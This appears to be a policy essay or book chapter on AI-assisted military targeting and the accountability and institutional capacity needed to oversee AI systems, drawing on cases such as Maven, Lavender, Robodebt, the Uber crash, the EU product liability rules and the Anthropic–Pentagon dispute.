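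Maven could have caused the extra strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But other things changed around the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump had designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That was nine months before Maven arrived, so the looser rules applied to all of the later period but less than half of the earlier one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

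The data also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other forces also carry out strikes in Somalia, so monitors may attribute some to the wrong country. The bigger problem is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Maven may have contributed to most of the 153 strikes or to hardly any.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that these data cannot establish AI's role. He concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did. However, the data also cannot rule out a benefit. Maven could have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more, and the totals would look the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in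 the same months and under the same rules.

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations that human review was only nominal concern Israel's war in Gaza. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to suggest targets, mainly buildings. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that a machine had generated 100 targets in a day, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year. Another system, Lavender, rated individuals by how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

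In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts of Lavender from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the military approved its wide use after a manual check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had only a loose link to an armed group or none at all. This estimate does not show how many of them the military attacked.

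One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human". Sources told +972 that the main check was whether the target was a man. This would catch an error where a suspect's phone had passed to his wife, but not one where a male rescue worker was wrongly flagged because his calls resembled a fighter's. The sources said Lavender made errors of the latter kind.

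The Israeli military gives a different account. It denies using AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It says such systems help only at the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which analysts must corroborate the information independently and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. A commander assessing a target should look at the underlying sensor data, the dates of images and the intercepted communications.

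These accounts could both be true, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Staff may have ignored the rules under pressure, or the rules for senior commanders may have differed from those for low-ranking suspects. Several officers gave first-hand accounts, but readers cannot question anonymous sources or tell how typical their experience was. The military could support its version with records showing when analysts opened each file, which other sources they consulted and how many suggestions they rejected. Without those records, the officers' testimony is better evidence of what some reviewers did than the military's procedures, which set out what should have happened.

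### Whether speed makes approval nominal

Critics generalise from cases like Lavender to AI-assisted targeting as a whole. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI increases the number of proposed targets faster than armies increase the number of reviewers.
2. Each reviewer therefore has less time per target.
3. A reviewer with too little time cannot look for evidence beyond the screen, and automation bias makes acceptance likely.
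4. So human approval becomes a formality.

Several experts have made similar arguments about the Iran war. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time people have to intervene.

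The worry is understandable given Maven's maximum output, which Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* puts at up to 1,000 proposed targets an hour. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each. But the pace of strikes in Iran was far lower. At 340 targets a day, 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have about 42 minutes per target. The real campaign must have involved many more people, but they also had to deal with proposals that never led to a strike, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The second step of the argument is plausible, but confirming it would require measured review times, which the Pentagon has not published.

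Defenders reply that AI gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". AI can also review video and images that people would not have time to examine. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software that searches all of them might find playgrounds as well as launchers.

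Whether analysts use the time that software saves for checking depends on how many targets commanders demand. Suppose an analyst works ten hours on one target and, as in Cukor's estimate, spends 582 minutes collecting data and 18 analysing it. If software cuts the collecting to 42 minutes per target, the analyst has nine hours left to check that target or work on others.

| Targets per ten-hour shift | Minutes to analyse each one |
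|---|---|
| 1, without the software | 18 |
| 1, with the software | 558 |
| 10, with the software | 18 |
| 12, with the software | 8 |

CSIS reports a tenfold rise in targets for the first day of the Iran war. In this example, a rise of that size would cancel the entire gain, and a larger one would leave less time for analysis than before.

In the best-known result in Maven's favour, about 20 people using it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. If Cukor's 3% held for the older cell, its analysis alone was the work of 60 people. The 20 people with Maven would then be doing the same amount of targeting with a third of the analysis. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different settings, but it also suggests that the army used the saved time to manage with fewer people.

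More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In August 2021 American forces tracked a white car through Kabul for about eight hours before destroying it, killing an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things. Defenders of AI can fairly say that slow human targeting also kills innocent people, and that an independent warning about children near the car might have helped.

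The critics' best evidence comes from experiments in which people deferred to wrong advice and from the testimony about Lavender. Neither measures how American officers reviewed targets in Iran. The defenders have good evidence that Maven saves labour, but much less evidence that it reduces mistakes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the published evidence includes no count of errors or civilian deaths that would show this.

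An army could test both claims in peacetime. It could give officers realistic target files, some with a planted error such as a clinic that had moved into a former barracks, and vary the time allowed and whether they had Maven. If officers with Maven caught more errors than those without it at the pace of a real campaign, the defenders would have a strong case. If they caught almost none with a minute per file, the commander would know that approval at that pace was nominal.

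Learning from real strikes requires records that the US military apparently does not keep. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said AI had helped identify targets in that night's raids on more than 85 sites. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian. When Airwars asked about AI's part in al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the officer had described.

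## Accountability when no one can fully explain the decision

Airwars could publish Central Command's reply about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, but it could not compel the command to give a better one. *Accountability* requires someone with that power. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

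The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only recommend a remedy, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. A hospital that posts its CT tool's miss rate on its website is being transparent, and it is also accountable for that rate if a regulator can ask why the rate doubled and restrict the tool's use.

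Accountability differs from causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. In the triage case, a software update made the network read an old heart rate, so the woman's score was too low. The update was causally responsible for the wrong score. An engineer deserves blame if she knew the update needed a test and skipped it. The vendor may be legally liable, with a duty to compensate the patient, even if all its engineers were careful. The hospital's chief executive is accountable to the regulator even if she had never heard of the heart-rate connection.

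Opacity can hide the cause of an error, which makes it harder to know whom to blame. It is a much weaker excuse for refusing to give an account, because people and organisations have to explain their own conduct. Although the chief executive cannot say why the network computes what it does, she can say who chose it, how they tested it, why nurses had three minutes per patient and what happened to the nurses' reports of wrong scores.

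### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the argument about machines in general, and Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) made a similar one about autonomous weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had the relevant knowledge and control.
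2. No operator has these over a learning system's particular output.
3. Nor does anyone else.
4. So when such an output does harm, no one is to blame.

Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which kinds of ground are easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for killings by an autonomous weapon: the programmer, the commander or the weapon itself. He finds it unfair to blame either person and pointless to punish a machine. He also believes that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the killing, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

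The first premise is true only if "relevant knowledge" means knowledge of the risk. A driver who reads messages at the wheel does not know whom she will hit, if anyone, but she deserves blame because she knows the danger. If knowledge of the risk is enough, it does not matter that nobody could predict the particular output.

The second premise holds for some operators but not others. A soldier who launches a weapon that picks its own target while out of radio contact has no control over that choice. But a radiologist who cannot control what a CT tool flags can still decide whether to look at the scan. Matthias bases the premise on machines that change their own rules during use, which not every opaque system does. The triage network's parameters stay fixed between updates, so the hospital can test exactly the version it will use.

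The third premise is the weakest, because the people who choose, test and deploy a system control much of the risk. A committee that has seen a CT tool's validation results knows roughly how many patients the tool will fail next month, even though nobody can tell in advance which ones. In one of Matthias's own examples, a system looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available, and its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would rarely miss a cancer. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for the false alarms if the limits are known beforehand. But somebody decided how many false alarms among healthy people were acceptable to find one more cancer, and a forum can ask that person to defend the choice.

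The argument does hold when everyone took reasonable care and the system failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. Such cases existed before AI. Matthias says that if a technician loses a remote-controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the cost. Learning systems may make these cases more common, which would be a good reason to decide in advance who pays.

A more practical worry is that control over the risk is spread so widely that nobody answers for it. The vendor told the hospital to validate the network on its own patients. The hospital relied on the vendor's trial, the safety officer checked the figures she was given, and the nurse was in a hurry. Each excuse may be reasonable, but together they leave the patient with no one to complain to. Political theorists call this *the problem of many hands*. A long delay between error and harm can make it worse.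 Responsible Statecraft points out that a classification error may enter a targeting model during training, years before a strike.

An organisation can reduce the problem by naming in advance the people who will answer for each part of the process. In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the lawyer Davit Khachatryan wants armies to link every stage of a system's life, from data collection to the review after a strike, to identifiable people with the power to act. He also wants armies to store those people's names with the system's logs.

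British banking already works somewhat like this. Since 2016 senior managers at banks have had written statements of what they are responsible for, and regulators can penalise those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The regulator judged how he had carried out his own responsibilities, and did not need to show that he had caused any particular fault in the software.

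### The moral crumple zone

Without such an arrangement, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology's reputation. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers.

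In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. It also found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software delayed emergency action for a second to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

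The Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some of the blame. The Safety Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash, so a defender of the prosecution can argue that she failed at her one task. But her job was as uneventful as the one in Sterz and colleagues' example of driverless vehicles, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was not watching the road. The criminal case covered her decisions in the car but not the earlier ones that made an inattentive driver so dangerous. Elish's idea is most useful as a reminder to investigate both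 sets of decisions.

### How the Robodebt inquiry assigned responsibility

A good inquiry can trace responsibility far beyond the employee closest to the decision. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel witnesses and documents, and it reported in July 2023. The software was simple, but it was unclear how an unlawful method had survived for more than four years. The commission therefore asked who had known of the legal problem, when they knew, and what they did about it.

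| Who | What the commission found |
|---|---|
| Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Advised in 2014 that averaging income might not comply with the law |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services | Knew that the proposal to the Cabinet was misleading and stayed silent |
| Scott Morrison, the minister who took it to the Cabinet | Did not ask why a plan that had needed new legislation no longer did, and so allowed the Cabinet to be misled; he rejects this finding |
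| Officials in both departments | Misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 |

The commission's findings are a fairly good answer to the worry that nobody can be held responsible when many people contribute to a decision. Responsibility was spread across two departments and several years, but the commission could still identify what particular people knew and failed to do. It found some people more at fault than others, and it looked beyond the staff who sent the letters.

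The commission could not punish anyone, so consequences had to come from other bodies. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referrals for civil and criminal action. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it could not sanction those who had left. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

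An inquiry like this is slow and expensive, and it needs a government willing to set it up. The Robodebt inquiry came after a change of government. An inquiry also depends on records, so one into an opaque model could ask the same questions about who knew of its weaknesses only if somebody had tested for them and written down the results.

### Accidents in war

Criminal law covers few mistaken strikes. Suppose an officer's software mistakes a clinic for a weapons store, and she approves the strike. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if she does it wilfully. An honest mistake is not wilful, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in one leading case. An officer who approved files without opening them might therefore be guilty, but a prosecutor would have to prove what was in her mind.

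Her commander may be guilty under the doctrine of *command responsibility*. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine can apply to commanders far from the scene, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officer made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, and software cannot commit one, so the commander is not liable under the doctrine.

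*State responsibility* does not depend on anyone's guilt. A state must make reparation if its armed forces break international law, for example by failing to take a feasible precaution such as getting a new photograph. But if the army took every feasible precaution and still hit the clinic, it may not have broken any rule. Crootof considers both standards appropriate but notes that together they create a loophole for accidents. Even when a state is responsible, the injured civilians may not receive any money.

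The Kabul strike of August 2021 is an example of this loophole. The Air Force inquiry found no violation of the laws of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. It offered condolence payments, but these are voluntary and are not an admission of legal fault.

Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) proposes making states pay for the harm their military operations do to civilians, whether or not the operations were lawful. A *tort* is a civil wrong for which victims can be compensated, so they would not have to prove a crime. They would receive official recognition as well as money, and armies would have a financial reason to avoid mistakes.

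That reason is stronger when the compensation is larger. Suppose an army plans to strike 1,000 fixed sites, five of which civilians now occupy. New photographs of all the sites would cost $10 million and reveal four of the five. If the army must pay $5 million in compensation for each mistaken strike, the photographs save $20 million. If it must pay only $50,000 per strike, or $5,000 to each of ten families, they save $200,000, and an army that cared only about money would not buy them.

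The main objection to compensation for lawful strikes is that it could reward an enemy for hiding among civilians, since the attacker would pay for the resulting deaths. Making the enemy pay a share could reduce this problem, but collecting it from an armed group would be difficult. States might also hide evidence to avoid paying. Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigators with binding access, modelled on civil aviation, and Crootof's proposal would probably need something similar. The larger obstacle is political, because the states that carry out the most strikes would have to agree to pay compensation.

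### The EU's new product liability rules

Civil law has long made manufacturers pay for some accidents without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly extends this rule to software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones.

Suppose the triage patient suffers lasting heart damage and sues the vendor. She must prove that the network was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. Since the evidence is on the vendor's computers, the directive helps her in several ways:

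- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the network was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.

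The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, but withholding records now hurts the company that has them, whereas in the Horizon cases it hurt the subpostmasters. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant also need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove.

The directive also partly answers Matthias. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely because the machine changed its own behaviour. The manufacturer can argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. The argument should fail if an ordinary validation test would have revealed the defect, even if nobody could have found it by reading the parameters.

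The directive leaves large gaps. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a person who wrongly loses a loan or a benefit has to rely on other laws. It also applies mainly to manufacturers. If the hospital's own technicians built the faulty heart-rate connection, the patient would probably have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

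### Whether suppliers can act as a check

Military suppliers face less of this pressure. Crootof writes that American contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the harm from defects. A supplier can still refuse to sell a system for a use it considers unsafe. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how effective such a refusal is.

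The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold "any veto power". Three days later President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

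Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The appeals ruling keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude.

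The appeals court's majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that this reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department finds unreasonable (quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, a 2026 analysis by the technology trade group CCIA). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree. The case was still open in November.

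The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military uses its software. Voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, and an army needs to know that its software will work during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the department or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court likewise held that the president and the secretary must balance the risks.

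The argument for listening to suppliers is that they know where their products fail. Crootof sees Anthropic's position as a contractor's report that its technology was not fit for a purpose. She finds it especially credible because contractors usually gain by exaggerating what their products can do. That incentive is also why she considers private companies a "structurally insufficient" check. Most have no commercial reason to speak up, and those that might speak up have now seen what happened to Anthropic.

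A supplier also sees little of what its customer does. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use were only contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the military used Claude. The appeals court gave more weight to restrictions built into the model, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin attributed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the commercial version of Claude rather than the one for national security users. Anthropic could not learn from either kind of restriction whether an officer had checked the date on a photograph.

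Suppliers are therefore better placed to warn about a system than to oversee its use. An army that wants their knowledge without giving them a veto could require them to disclose test results and known failures to its own reviewers, who would need the authority to stop the system themselves.

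## Institutional capacity: staff, time, access and authority

*Institutional capacity* means the staff, time, skills, data access, authority and money that let an organisation oversee a system in practice. For example, an army that requires its suppliers to hand over test results needs people who can understand the results and have time to read them. Capacity is best measured by what the organisation can do on an ordinary day, when some staff are absent and work is backing up.

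Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law, although a system that breaks the law of war is unusable whatever its ethics. They want the ministry to work out what the law requires and write it down. That would help, but only if somebody has the time and skill to apply the guidance. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that governments treat human judgement as a procedural requirement, when they should build it as a capability by giving commanders training, time, authority and support.

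### The parts of capacity

| Part | On paper | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The organisation keeps a list of its AI systems | Visit an office at random and see whether every tool in use is on the list |
| Trained reviewers | All reviewers have taken a course | They catch most planted errors |
| Protected time | Job descriptions mention oversight | Reviewers still get their hours in the busiest week of the year |
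| Independent testing | The vendor supplied a validation report | People outside the project tested the system on local cases |
| Access to data and model versions | The organisation keeps logs | An engineer can rerun a decision from last month |
| Contract rights | The supplier promises to cooperate | The supplier has handed over test results on request |
| Authority to stop use | A senior manager may suspend the system | Whoever is on call at night can do it too |
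| Working alternative | There is a contingency plan | Staff have worked without the system this year |

Several of these also appear in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which looked for recurring themes in earlier reviews of medical AI. It identified local validation, planned monitoring, escalation procedures and criteria for suspension, but says this is not a validated checklist. Nobody has measured how much harm each item prevents.

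The working alternative is easy to neglect because nobody needs it while the system runs. Suppose the hospital with the triage network sees 100 emergency patients a day, and a nurse needs three minutes longer per patient with the paper rules than with the network. Switching the network off then requires five extra hours of nursing time a day. If the department can't find those hours, the clinical lead will hesitate to suspend the network, even if the policy clearly gives her the power to do so.

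### The staffing sum

Suppose a welfare agency's software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and a careful review of each file takes 20 minutes.

people needed = recommendations × minutes per review / (60 × hours per shift)

That comes to 333 hours, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If the agency allows 20 seconds per file, one person can review the same files in under six hours. In both cases the agency can truthfully report that a human reviewed every recommendation. But a reviewer with 20 seconds can read a name, a score and a proposed decision, and doesn't have time to open the claimant's payslips.

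Forty-two reviewers is also too few for a real agency. If reviewers can concentrate on files for six hours of each shift, the agency needs 56 on duty. If it also operates every day of the year and each reviewer works 220 days, it needs about 92 on the payroll.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. Such a minimum limits how many decisions an organisation can review. Ten reviewers who spend 20 minutes on each file can clear 240 a day. If the agency has 1,000 recommendations to review each day, the other 760 have to wait unless it hires more reviewers. If a manager sets the minimum but keeps the daily target at 1,000, reviewers will soon ignore one or the other.

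Few organisations will pay for 92 reviewers. Two common ways to need fewer are to review a random sample, or to sort cases into *risk tiers* and spend most of the time on those where a mistake would do most harm. In the table's last row, reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 100 high-risk files and five minutes on each of 300 medium-risk files, and read 30 of the 600 low-risk files in full.

| Arrangement | Hours a day | People on eight-hour shifts | Files nobody reads |
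|---|---|---|---|
| Every file, 20 minutes | 333 | 42 | 0 |
| Every file, 20 seconds | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Random 10%, 20 minutes | 33 | 5 | 900 |
| Risk tiers | 68 | 9 | 570 |

If 100 of the day's recommendations are wrong, a 10% sample will contain about ten of them, and the other 90 will take effect. Sampling therefore does little for most of the people affected by the errors. It is still a good way for the agency to find out how often the software fails, because after 20 working days the reviewers will have read 2,000 files and can estimate the error rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

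Tiers protect more people per hour of work if the sorting is sound. It is safer to sort by how much damage a wrong output would do and whether anyone could undo it than by the system's own score. The 58-year-old woman with the aching jaw had a predicted risk of 4%, so sorting by score would have put her in the tier that hardly anyone reads.

People can also misjudge that damage. American hospitals are more likely to locally test models that predict risks for inpatients than models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes researchers who suspect that staff wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk. A wrong bill can put a family in debt, and a follow-up model that overlooks a patient may leave her untreated for months.

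### How many hospitals test their own systems

A vendor's accuracy figures may not hold in another hospital, so local testing is one of the better signs of a hospital's capacity to oversee AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had predictive models built into their patient record systems. The table shows the share of those hospitals that had done each kind of check, using their own data, for all or most of their models.

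| Check | All | Independent hospitals | Members of a hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 41% | 76% |
| Bias | 57% | 31% | 62% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 38% | 62% |

The overall share testing all or most models has risen from 63% a year earlier for accuracy and from 44% for bias. But the figures are self-reported, about half of the hospitals surveyed did not respond, and a "test" could mean anything from an afternoon's work to a month's.

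The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, but 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Another department may have done the testing. Three-quarters of hospitals held more than one body accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. That could mean that models get several layers of review, or that each committee assumes another is reviewing them.

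Money probably explains much of the gap between independent hospitals and groups. The University of Minnesota, describing research on the 2023 survey, reports that hospitals with more funds and technical expertise did more testing. A group can also spread the cost of one data scientist over 20 hospitals, but its central test may miss local problems. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or on one generation of equipment.

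Two smaller surveys from 2026 suggest that hospitals introduce AI tools faster than they can check them. *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026) reports that 92% of more than two dozen health system leaders said they evaluate outside AI tools before use, but only 44% had a dedicated platform or environment for testing them. In the other survey, reported in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026), almost three-quarters of healthcare organisations said they at least sometimes deploy AI tools or agents without formal approval from their IT department. Imprivata, the company behind that survey, sells security software and benefits from alarming results. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a hospital can test every tool it knows about and have others it doesn't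 know about.

### What auditors find in government agencies

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that in the early inventories for the 2022 fiscal year, five agencies gave complete information about each use, while 15 left gaps or made errors. According to the news site FedScoop, the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, more than three years after a law made publication compulsory.

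GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes. The agency's inventory of AI uses grew from ten in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. Part of the growth came from finding systems that had been running for years, so a longer list can be a sign of better oversight. But the auditors also found that the inventory left out several AI tools bought to help build criminal cases. The IRS had started work in November 2022 on a system that flags employees and other users as possible insider threats, but did not list it until June 2025, so anyone who relied on the inventory to decide what to check would have missed it for more than two and a half years.

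Outsiders see even less. In December 2024, the IRS had 107 AI uses on its internal list and 49 on its public one. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research, and a tax authority has good reason not to reveal how it detects fraud. But taxpayers can't contest a system they don't know about, so undisclosed systems need stronger internal checks.

The IRS had also lost many of the people who could do such checks. In 2025, one research and analysis unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The agency still planned to use more AI, but its officials told the auditors that they had not identified the skills they needed or planned how to replace them. Several bodies oversaw individual systems, but none managed the agency's AI investments as a whole. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including a workforce plan and better quality checks on the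 inventory.

### What a contract has to secure

Much of an organisation's capacity depends on its suppliers, since they hold the model, its earlier versions and often the logs. Four in five US hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that supplies their patient records, according to Chang and colleagues. The gastroenterology review recommends settling data access, software versions, updates, auditability and responsibility for harm before buying. In the triage example, the hospital would want at least these rights:

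- notice of every update, and enough time to test it before it goes live
- a way to return to the previous version if the new one does worse
- its own copy of the logs, in a format that its staff can read without the vendor's help
- the vendor's results on groups of patients for whom the network does badly
- permission to show all of this to an outside tester or a regulator.

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Sari and Evans make this argument about the British military, where companies develop much of the AI on their own initiative. The law of war binds the state but doesn't oblige companies to make their products comply. A company may therefore spend years on a targeting aid that doesn't record its sources, and the Ministry of Defence then has to choose between an expensive redesign and a system that may put it in breach of the law. Sari and Evans want the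 ministry to tell companies early and in detail what it will require.

Many buyers lack the staff to write such requirements. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* lists a shortage of talent and confusing costs among the barriers agencies face. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* adds problems in protecting government data and intellectual property rights. One easy remedy is to copy clauses that worked for other buyers, and the government is building a shared online library for such lessons. But GAO found that four agencies, including the Department of Defense, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Officials said they weren't ready to contribute to the library because no policy required them to collect lessons.

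A small hospital may have no bargaining power and have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It could join with other hospitals to negotiate, or ask a larger group to share its test results. If the vendor still refuses to say when it updates the model, the hospital can take that refusal into account when judging the vendor.

### The Pentagon's testers and civilian-harm staff

An organisation can lose capacity much faster than it can build it. The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions, and it reports separately from the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said much of its work was redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds,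 although the Senate's draft bill would give it more work on AI. Some of the old work may well have been duplication, but the remaining staff would have to test AI systems that change with every software update, while a conventional missile may stay the same for years.

The Pentagon also had a programme to reduce the harm that its operations do to civilians. Its action plan, published in August 2022, included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk. Crootof writes that the department then adopted a formal policy, set up new internal institutions and hired approximately 166 people. That is a small number for a department with almost three million military and civilian personnel. Their job was to improve how others reviewed strikes, for example by helping commands to map where civilians live and question their own assumptions about a target, and by improving how the military investigates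 reports of harm. They were not expected to review each strike themselves.

The programme had a military purpose as well as a humanitarian one. Researchers who had studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. A strike on the wrong building also misses the intended target. The researchers found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so this doesn't prove that protecting civilians makes missions succeed, but it is evidence against the idea that the two goals usually conflict.

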